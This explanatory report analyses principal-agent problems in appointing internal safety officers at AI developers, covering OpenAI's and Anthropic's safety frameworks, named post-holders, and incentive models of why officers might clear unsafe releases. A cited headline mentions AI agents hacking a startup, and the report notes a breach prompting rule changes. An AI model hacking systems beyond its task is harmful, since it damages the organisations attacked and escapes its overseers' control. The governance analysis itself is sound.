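# Principal-agent problems in appointing internal safety officers at AI developers

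## What does an internal safety officer at an AI developer do?

An internal safety officer at an AI developer is a named person responsible for judging or reducing the risks of its models across the whole company. The job title varies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had a head of safety systems and a Head of Preparedness, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer works for executives who want both to release models and to keep them safe, and depends on practitioners, the researchers and engineers who train, test and release them.

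Most such posts are tied to a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. The harms in question are thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Someone has to decide whether a model is capable enough to contribute to harm on that scale, and test results alone do not settle the question. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced in the change log of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments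 that were "more subjective than we would like".

This report is about human safety officers, who have a boss, a salary and a contract. Some researchers also apply principal-agent theory to AI systems, treating the system as an agent whose aims may differ from its user's, which is a different question.

### Principals and agents

Suppose a couple buying an old house pay a surveyor to inspect it. Economists call the couple the principal, who delegates a task, and the surveyor the agent, who carries it out with aims or knowledge of their own. Both want to find out whether the roof is sound, but the surveyor wants this only up to a point, and would also like to finish early and stay on good terms with the estate agent who sends most of the work.

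The couple cannot see whether the surveyor climbed into the loft or just looked up from the landing. This is hidden action, which means the principal cannot observe what the agent does. The couple also cannot tell when they hire the surveyor whether he or she is any good, or afterwards whether the surveyor noticed a stain on a beam and left it out of the report. Both are examples of hidden information, which means the principal cannot observe what the agent knows or what the agent is like. Economists usually discuss hidden action under the name "moral hazard", and they use "adverse selection" for cases where the principal cannot tell good candidates from bad ones before hiring.

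The couple can ask the surveyor's earlier clients, pay for a second survey, or sue if the roof leaks. All of these depend on someone eventually noticing a problem. A bad roof will leak within a winter or two, but if the surveyor skipped the loft and the roof happens to hold, the couple will never find out that the loft went unchecked. A safety officer's principals are often in the same position, because a release that goes well is weak evidence that the officer judged it well, particularly when the feared event was unlikely.

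### The chain of delegation

At an AI developer the delegation runs through several pairs of hands:

public → board → chief executive → safety officer → practitioners

The public bears much of the risk from a powerful model but has no means of inspecting one, so it delegates oversight, mainly through law. For example, OpenAI wrote its second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Within the company, the board supervises the chief executive, who wants the company to succeed. The chief executive cannot personally check every evaluation and so delegates risk assessment to a safety officer. The officer cannot run every test either and relies on practitioners.

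The officer is therefore an agent to the people above them and a principal to the people below them, so the problem of the house survey arises in both relationships.

A chief executive relies on the officer to assess a model's risks. When the officer reports that the remaining risk is acceptable, the executive cannot easily tell how hard the officer looked or whether the officer left doubts out of the summary. The officer may also demand tests that add little, because people rarely blame a safety officer for testing too much. An executive without the technical background will find that just as hard to detect.

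The safety officer is a principal to the staff who test the models. To learn what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. They might let the model reason at length before it answers, or take the best of many attempts. If they skip this work, the model scores lower on tests of dangerous capabilities, which can make it look safer than it is. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including these two. The company had disclosed the limitation internally and thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly understated the model's abilities. But an officer who saw only the scores could not have spotted the problem.

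These two problems compound. A reassuring report may reach the chief executive because the model is safe, because the testers did not test it hard enough, or because the officer softened their findings. The report could read the same in all three cases, and the board and the public are even further removed from the testing.

The lower link is also weaker than in the textbook case, where the principal hires the agent and can stop paying them. Most practitioners' reporting line, the chain of people who direct, assess, pay and can dismiss them, does not include the safety officer. When OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025, it offered "a small, high-impact team" and expected the rest of the work to be done in partnership with other groups. An officer in that position needs careful work from people whose promotions someone else decides.

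### Three jobs under one title

Safety research, judging whether a model may proceed, and policing compliance are different kinds of work, though companies often put them under one title.

Safety research means finding out how models could cause harm and developing ways to prevent it. OpenAI's job advert *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* described the Preparedness team's work as predicting how the capabilities and bad tendencies of the company's models will develop, keeping safeguards on schedule to meet future threats, and maintaining the framework that sets the targets. A leader of this work needs deep technical knowledge. Outsiders can judge much of the output because it consists of methods, tools and papers.

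Judging whether a model may proceed resembles a building inspector's work. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out the steps. Testers run automated evaluations, which are practical to repeat for each release, and sometimes add slower ones with human experts. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model at the level OpenAI labels High, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and the risk that remains. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group considers both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. At the higher level, Critical, the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

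The hard part is judging whether messy results meet a written threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level, and it changed its assessment after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. In the framework, the threshold concerns a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A person has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be, usually with a launch date in view. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out.

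Policing compliance means checking whether the company did what its own policy, or the law, requires. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 review found that the company had finished one round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. Finding that delay only required checking dates. Noticing the missing elicitation techniques in the same review took expertise, and a compliance officer with a checklist would probably have marked the tests as done. Anthropic also has a channel for staff to report suspected breaches of the policy, and in early 2026 it added a way for them to ask about possible breaches informally.

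The standards for compliance and judgement can differ even within one company. OpenAI's document for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of losses, from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. A risk can therefore be a legal matter for OpenAI even if it is far too small for the Preparedness Framework to cover. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the regulatory document, though people in the safety posts are among those who may propose changes.

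Which of the three jobs an officer holds matters because the jobs can conflict. Someone who has spent a year building a safeguard is badly placed to rule that it does not work. An excellent researcher may dislike telling colleagues that they broke a rule. Even running the review is substantial work. In *Program Manager, Safety*, OpenAI sought someone to streamline its safety review and bring together contributions from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

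### The posts in late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detail about who advises and who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group is a committee rather than a safety officer as defined here, but the officers' work feeds into it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes the final decisions within the group, but leadership can overrule them. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them. Executives' power to override the group has drawn criticism, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing it. These rules may soon change,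 since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. The group was still part of the process in November, when OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its determinations may go to the group for review.

OpenAI's head of safety systems runs the department that builds evaluations and safeguards and works on deployment decisions. Saachi Jain became interim head in July 2026 and reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Stan (2026) added in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was looking for a permanent head. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic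 model risks*, 2026), but it is unclear from this whether the search had ended.

Glaese's position is unusual because one executive answers for both research and safety. It seems to carry real authority over practitioners. When OpenAI tightened its requirements for training runs in August, Glaese said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the runs met them, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Few safety officers can give a research team such an order. But Glaese is also responsible for the research that such a halt delays.

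OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is the post whose terms are best known, because the company advertised it. Aleksander Madry, an earlier holder, moved to other work at the company in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The advert, *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity and placed the job in the Safety Systems department. The holder would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework, build evaluations and models of how threats arise, oversee the design of safeguards, and make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". This wording describes an advisory role, and the advert mentions no power to stop a launch. The job also mixes research with judgement, since the person who builds the tests and coordinates the safeguards also guides how the results are interpreted.

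The employment terms were ordinary for a technology company, although the job may require the holder to disappoint the employer. Employment was at will, so OpenAI could end it at any time without showing cause. The company could change pay based on individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions. It also offered equity and performance bonuses. The advert asked for someone who could balance scientific depth with shipping work "on tight timelines".

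Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 3 February 2026 that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Bloomberg covered the appointment in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said the two would work together on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" was possible and that there was little time.

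By August Scandinaro had moved to a narrower role focused on the implications of AI that improves itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness. The company named the post in its regulatory document in May, and the post still existed in July (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). In August an OpenAI spokesperson denied a report that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team, but described separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, and did not mention a single head of preparedness.

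Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was, on paper, a stronger post. Under the second version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer also oversaw compliance and received reports of breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post that month. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. The officer does not appear in the policy's change log. The post may still exist, but it is safest to assume that the officer shared the power to decide only in 2024 and 2025. According to the log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a larger role in 2026. The Trust is a body outside management that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and it can now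 ask for outside review of the company's risk reports.

| Post | Last known holder | Who appoints | Reports to | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Saachi Jain (interim in July 2026) | OpenAI's executives | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Advises on release |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026; on other work by August | Sam Altman announced the choice | Safety Systems department, according to the advert | Advises |
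| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | A committee, with one-year terms | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Advises |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, from October 2024 | Not in the change log | Not in the change log | Decided jointly with the chief executive in 2024–25 |

Other developers have divided the work differently. In the safety frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind left approval to internal councils and Microsoft left it to executive officers or their delegates. If a release goes wrong, outsiders will find it harder to tell whose judgement failed when a council approved it, though a council is also harder to pressure than one employee. Both companies may have changed their arrangements since. Each company's current framework is the best source for its arrangements in late 2026, as it is for Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer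 such as DeepSeek. OpenAI's titles are a poor guide to what these frameworks contain.

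## Why might a safety officer fail to stop an unsafe release?

A competent officer who has read the test results correctly may still clear a model that ought to wait. Raising the alarm has an immediate downside for the officer, while clearing the model has none unless harm follows, and serious harm is unlikely for any single release. Simple arithmetic shows how far the officer's choice can differ from the one the company or the public would make.

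### A model of the decision

Let p be the probability that a release leads to serious harm. The officer has seen the evidence and knows p, while the executives and the public do not. Stopping the release removes the risk but has a cost, c. If the release goes ahead and the harm happens, the loss is L. Going ahead therefore costs p × L on average, and a party prefers to stop when

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

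The ratio c / L is that party's threshold. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Party | Cost of stopping (c) | Loss if harm follows (L) | Threshold (c / L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Company | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Officer | 2 | 20 | 10% |

A delay costs the company 100 in lost sales, and for simplicity the public loses the same amount by waiting for the product. If the model causes harm, the public loses 100,000. The company loses only 10,000, through lawsuits and departing customers, because it doesn't bear most of the victims' losses. An officer loses 2 for raising the alarm, through a smaller bonus and a stalled career, and 20 in earnings and reputation for clearing a harmful model.

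Suppose the tests put p at 5%. The company's expected loss from release is 500, five times the cost of a delay, so its executives would want to stop. The officer expects to lose 1 by clearing the model and 2 by objecting, so the officer clears it. If p is 0.5%, the company's expected loss is only 50, which is less than the cost of a delay. The executives would then want to release the model, and even an officer perfectly loyal to the company would clear it, although the public's expected loss is 500.

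Between 1% and 10%, the problem is between the company and its employee, and executives have their own reasons to fix it by changing the officer's terms of employment. Between 0.1% and 1%, the company's interest conflicts with the public's, and a bonus scheme designed to serve the company won't resolve that conflict.

### What moves the officer's threshold

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the officer's position. These figures are invented too.

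| Officer's position | Cost of raising the alarm | Loss if harm follows a clearance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Owns 0.1% of the company and must keep the shares | 2.1 | 30 | 7% |
| Owns 0.1% and can sell before harm shows | 2.1 | 20 | 10.5% |
| One-in-five chance that an alarm leads to dismissal, which costs 10 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Forfeits 10 of deferred pay if harm follows | 2 | 30 | 6.7% |
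| Even chance that investigators find ignored warnings, which costs a further 40 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Takes blame only for disasters | 0.01 | 20 | 0.05% |

Equity can raise or lower the officer's threshold, the probability of harm above which they would sound the alarm. An officer who owns 0.1% of the company bears 0.1% of its losses, which adds $100,000 to their cost of a delay and $10 million to their loss from harm. As the stake grows, the threshold falls towards the company's 1% but never below it. The stake must be very large to have much effect. Ten million dollars of stock in a trillion-dollar company is one part in 100,000, so the officer would bear only $100,000 of a $10 billion loss. If the officer can sell before any harm comes to light, the shares only add to the cost of delay. If an officer is about to sell $10 million of stock and a delay would cut the price by a tenth, sounding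 the alarm costs them a total of $3 million and the threshold rises to 15%.

In the table, fear of dismissal doubles the officer's threshold for raising the alarm. Deferred pay, which the company holds back for some years and cancels if harm follows, lowers the threshold. But if a dismissed officer also forfeits the deferred pay, the one-in-five risk of dismissal costs the officer 4 instead of 2. Raising the alarm then costs 6 in total, so the threshold is 6/30, or 20%, the same as without deferred pay.

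The officer and executives will be more careful about dismissing testers' warnings if investigators might later find that they ignored them. If a written warning would double the company's loss after a disaster, to 20,000, the company's own threshold falls to 0.5%. But the possibility of an investigation also gives everyone a reason to keep doubts out of writing, or to skip the test that might raise them.

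The calculation so far assumes that an alarm always stops the release. Suppose instead that executives override three alarms in four. If a disaster would ruin the officer's career with or without an objection, objecting averts that loss only a quarter of the time, and the threshold rises to 40%. If a recorded objection clears the officer of blame, the threshold stays at 10%. An officer who expects to be overruled therefore has a much stronger reason to object if the objection is recorded.

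The last row of the table describes the opposite failure, in which the officer gets no credit for a launch and no criticism for a delay. The worst consequence of raising the alarm is an awkward meeting, so the officer's threshold drops to 0.05%, half the public's. At a p of 0.06%, the officer stops a release whose expected harm to the public is 60, even though the delay costs 100. Executives will also learn that this officer objects to nearly every capable model, so an objection will give them little reason to stop any particular one.

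A company cannot easily remove the penalty for giving a warning without changing anything else, and Levitt and Snyder (1997) explained why in *Is no news bad news?*. In their model, an agent works on a project and privately receives a signal of whether it will succeed. The principal can obtain that signal at no cost only if she will not then intervene in a way that affects the outcome. If she might cancel the project, the agent's early effort has less influence on the final result, so a reward for good results motivates less effort. Levitt and Snyder therefore concluded that the contract has to reward early warning, and that the principal should if possible commit to letting some projects run that she expects to lose money.

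The agent in the paper resembles the researchers who train a model more than the officer who reviews it. Researchers gain from a successful launch and are often the first to notice something odd, so the officer depends on them for bad news that they have reason to withhold. The paper's advice to let some bad projects run does not apply well to AI releases, because the principal in the paper bears the loss from a failed project, while the loss from a dangerous model falls mostly on other people.

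### Rewards for work that can be measured

Pay also affects how hard someone chooses to look for danger before the officer makes any decision. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Its opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

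For a single task, or for tasks that do not interact, their formula for the best rate of incentive pay is

rate = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²),

where B′ is what a little more effort is worth to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. Noisier measurement calls for weaker incentives, but the rate stays above zero.

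When an agent has a second task, the best level of performance pay can fall to zero. Suppose both tasks draw on the same attention, and the principal can measure only one of them. The agent will do some of each only if another hour on either brings the same gain. Another hour of unmeasured work earns nothing extra, so if measured work earns a bonus, the agent will abandon the unmeasured task. If that task is indispensable, the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a home-improvement contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose attention to detail the owner cannot. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

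The result assumes that the tasks compete for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task helps both. Some tasks at an AI developer do support each other. For instance, good testing software helps staff finish evaluations on time and try more ways to draw out a model's abilities. In the last week before a launch, however, investigating a puzzling test result takes time away from the report that is due. The lapses in Anthropic's 2024 review involved both measurable work (late evaluations) and unmeasured work (missing elicitation techniques). The result also assumes that the unmeasured work is indispensable, which fits well because a low score from a half-hearted test is of very little use.

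The theory therefore favours a flat salary for safety officers and testers, with no bonus for launches, completed evaluations or published papers. Equity is a problem on this view because the share price responds to sales much faster than to careful testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post combined the two kinds of task, research and judgement.

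Companies in other industries often behave as the theory predicts. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom cited, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay based on profit or sales. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant damages his or her own asset, whereas a manager on commission who did the same would damage the company's. Similarly, a safety officer with a launch bonus would be risking the public's safety.

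### Why subordinates agree with the boss

An officer who has investigated thoroughly still has to report the result to someone who probably already has an opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. This incentive arises because the firm wants people to work hard, so it exists even if the supervisor isn't vain.

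*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes the mechanism. A boss needs to know some number, such as the probability of harm. An employee can estimate it, more accurately with more effort. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's effort only by comparing the two estimates, because a careless answer will usually be further from the boss's own. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks and moving the answer towards it.

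Suppose an officer estimates from tests that p is 3%, but has gathered from meetings that the chief executive thinks it is about 0.2%. A report of 3% may look like poor work. The company in the model stops any release if the reported p is above 1%, so a report of 3% would stop this one. If the officer reports 0.8% instead, the release goes ahead, and the executive loses the information he or she was paying the officer to provide.

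Prendergast's result depends on the boss never having anything better than his or her own opinion to judge a subordinate's report against. This is close to true for the probability of a rare catastrophe, since a release is almost as likely to go well if the risk is 3% as if it is 0.2%. It is often false for a model's abilities, because outside users may soon show that the model can do something the officer said it could not, and the company can then judge the officer against the facts. The theory should therefore apply most strongly where a report moves from what a model can do to how likely it is to cause a disaster.

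An Overcoming Bias post objected that a boss in the model ought to hide his or her opinion until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. The post suggested that such bosses have bosses of their own, who may take disagreement from subordinates as a sign of incompetence. A chief executive who must reassure a board and investors is in that position. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes the theory's central trade-off, showing that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and a truthful report from the employee. Yes-men are therefore not inevitable, but such a contract needs a principal who wants the truth, and an executive committed to a launch date may prefer a low risk estimate.

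Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, which again points to a flat salary. Some people also gain by disagreeing. According to Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, people may defy an instruction in order to appear capable when only they know how accurate their information is. A safety officer with that motive would object too often.

### Why staff avoid lonely warnings

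Safety staff care what their bosses, colleagues and future employers think of their judgement. Economists call models of this motive career-concern models. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore their own information.

In an invented example, two testers each have an even chance of being good at the job. A good tester reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, so a tester of unknown quality is right 70% of the time. Everyone begins 60% confident that the model is safe. The first tester reports that it is safe, but the second tester's results point to danger. The two findings cancel out, so the second tester is again 60% confident that the model is safe.

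Observers will put the chance that a tester is good at 64% if events prove the tester right and at 17% if they prove the tester wrong. The two testers' combined evidence implies a 40% chance of danger. The second tester can therefore expect a reputation of 36% from reporting danger (0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 17%) and 45% from reporting safety, and so reports that the model is safe. Management sees two experts agree, even though the chance of danger is far above every threshold in the first table.

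Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required good managers to make similar mistakes. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the idea that smart agents see part of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, so agreeing with others looks smart and spreads the blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, proved that this assumption is unnecessary except in a special case. In the example above, where the testers' errors are independent, the special case would be an initial confidence of exactly 50%. They also showed that, whatever the initial belief, someone in a long enough line of such agents will start to herd.

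The remaining assumptions are that people hear each other's opinions before giving their own, and that observers judge them by whether they turn out to be right. Members of a safety team certainly hear each other's opinions quickly in the days before a launch, though a company could collect written views separately first. The outcome is harder to observe than in the theory, because if a warning stops a release, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. A tester who was right to object therefore stays at 36% instead of rising to 64%.

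People who work at AI companies also have a reputation with other employers as well as their own. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Jan Leike, a leader of safety work at OpenAI, quit in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and had announced a move to Anthropic by the end of the month. Public dissent did not end his career in the industry, but he was well known, and a junior tester has less protection. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* makes a similar prediction about experts in general, arguing that a high reputation makes them more confident in their own information and shields them if things go badly. The paper's test of this idea compared award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability.

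### Pay and equity at AI companies

Published pay figures mostly cover all staff, so it is hard to tell what incentives safety staff have. The main exception is OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post, which offered a salary of $555,000 plus equity. The published figures don't include the size of the equity grant, which probably matters more than the salary. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees. An officer who received only that average would get nearly three times as much in stock as in salary. Total pay would be about $2 million, so the invented cost of an alarm in the model is roughly one year's pay.

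Staff incentives depend as much on when employees can sell their shares as on how many they hold. OpenAI told employees they would no longer have to wait six months before their equity began to vest, or become theirs. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff who had worked there at least two years, with a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Any safety employee who accepted turned part of their stake into cash, which would keep its value even if a later disaster lowered the share price.

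Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised the financial stakes. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company took in $81.3 billion. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* noted that the filing did not disclose individual employees' holdings, and that vesting conditions and staged limits on sales affect when staff can cash out. The second row of the table above applies while those limits last, and the third row applies once they expire.

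OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that equity can influence how staff act collectively. The board dismissed Altman, which seemed likely to greatly reduce a valuation of more than $80 billion. Five days later it reinstated him after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who, as TIME pointed out, held valuable equity. This is weak evidence about the employees' motives, since they may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. But they had a great deal of money at risk, which gave them a reason to side with him.

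### How far business sense and conviction close the gap

The model already counts the damage a disaster would do to the company's business, which is why the company's threshold is 1% and not higher. That damage gives executives a reason to change how they pay the officer, to lower the officer's 10% threshold. It doesn't narrow the remaining tenfold gap between the company's threshold and the public's unless the company expects to lose more than 10,000 in a disaster.

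A very valuable company might have a business reason to be more cautious than the public would require. If a catastrophe would destroy a firm worth a trillion dollars, the loss in the model is 1,000,000 and the highest chance of harm the firm would accept is 0.01%, which is stricter than the public's threshold. The business argument for caution is therefore strong for a disaster that investigators would trace to one company and that the company would not survive. It is weaker for harm that is hard to trace, such as a cyberattack in which an AI model was one tool among several. It is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the harm to the public were ten trillion dollars, the public's threshold would be 0.001%, again ten times stricter than the company's. Competition widens the gap. If a delay let a rival take customers worth 1,000, a company facing the original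 loss of 10,000 would accept a 10% chance of harm.

Concern for the public can lower an officer's threshold for stopping a release further than pay can. Suppose the officer weighs the public's losses at one-thousandth of his or her own, and so would give up $1,000 to spare the public a loss of $1 million. That adds 100 to the officer's loss from harm and 0.1 to the loss from a delay, and the threshold falls from 10% to 1.75%. At a weight of one-hundredth, it falls to about 0.3%, lower than any amount of company stock could make it. Weights of this size are plausible because many people take safety jobs out of fear of what AI might do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage also depends on people doing some work without incentive pay.

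A company cannot see how much a candidate cares about safety. Anthropic asks applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to reports collected by The Free Press Journal. Most applicants can guess the right answer, though one anonymous candidate wrote online that they would not be happy with that outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before mission (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described "IPO hopefuls" alongside effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. It also described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

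An officer may also favour release because they sincerely believe that the public is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. If a delay would hand the lead to a careless rival, at a loss to the public of 10,000, the officer with a weight of one-hundredth again has a threshold of 10%. The officer's belief may be correct, but it is also convenient for anyone who owns the company's shares, and neither the executives nor the officer can easily tell whether the officer holds it because it is correct or because it is convenient.

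If conviction does keep the officer's threshold at 0.3%, the officer will object to a release when p is 0.5%, but the executives, whose threshold is 1%, will still want to go ahead. If they can override the officer, they will release the model.

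## How can a leader who cannot judge the work choose a safety officer?

The officer in the previous section could read the evidence correctly but might not act on it. A chief executive hiring for the post can't take that skill for granted. Competence is hidden information, and a leader without a technical background has trouble telling which candidates have it. Altman may well have been right when he called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" for OpenAI's preparedness job, but only another expert could have checked.

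### Experts and pretenders

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, described this problem in *What Money Cannot Buy*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2020. His example, which he used again in a follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox. Louis could have paid the farmer any sum, but thousands of healers claimed to offer some protection against smallpox, and the king could not tell whose method worked. A bigger reward would have brought more healers to court without helping him recognise the right one.

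Hiring someone to choose the healer would not have solved the king's problem, because telling a good judge of healers from a bad one is no easier than choosing a healer. Wentworth thought that laypeople can use some rough signs of expertise, but that many pretenders would pass and nothing fully replaces being an expert oneself.

*Professional service outsourcing, asymmetric information and wage inequality* (Fuchs and Garicano, 2012) presents a mathematical model of a similar market. People in the model differ in know-how and can either do productive work or become consultants and sell advice to workers who get stuck. Clients cannot see how much a consultant knows. If they also cannot verify whether the advice solved the problem, they must pay the same fee either way. The least able people then have a strong incentive to pose as experts, because they would earn little from productive work.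 Advice becomes worthless and the market collapses. If clients can pay by results, the market can survive, and the best consultants, who take on the hardest problems, bear the full gain or loss from their advice.

The theories in the previous section favoured a flat salary, but such a salary appeals to pretenders as much as to experts. A company that pays its safety officer this way therefore depends more on choosing well.

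*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about an investor who tries to add expertise to a company that lacks it. The investor, Amber, has backed a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that someone could trick the drones into handing over money. The head of the project, Mr. Topaz, answers that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give Topaz a few tips, and later suggests that the investors press him to appoint a "Special Advisor on Robustness".

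Topaz lacks what security professionals call the security mindset, a habit of looking at a system and seeing how someone could make it fail. Bruce Schneier, quoted on LessWrong's *security mindset* page, wrote that people who have it can't walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift. Coral thinks this talent is separate from both intelligence and programming ability, so Topaz's real advances in drone technology aren't evidence that he has it.

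Coral expects the special adviser to fail for two reasons. People without the mindset cannot recognise it in others, so the company would probably hire someone who only talks gravely about risk. A real expert would do little better, because an adviser has to win an argument every time security takes extra time or money, and would soon use up the goodwill of the people in charge. For a new kind of secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

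Coral also argues that advice does little for a project that is very likely to fail. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. On this view, a good safety officer helps most at a company that is already fairly careful.

The dialogue is fiction, and its conclusion is harsher than its evidence supports. Coral infers that the talent is rare from how insecure most software is, citing websites that require a punctuation mark in every password. But companies whose engineers know better may still neglect security because customers don't pay for it. Topaz is also an extreme case, since he doesn't know what he is missing and would take offence if told. A chief executive who admits they can't judge safety work can at least get help choosing a safety officer. That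 help would not solve the adviser's second problem, a lack of authority.

### Why a clean record proves little

Disasters are rare even when a safety officer is careless, so a chief executive can learn very little from how many happened under a candidate. A layperson choosing a surgeon can learn more from how many patients survived.

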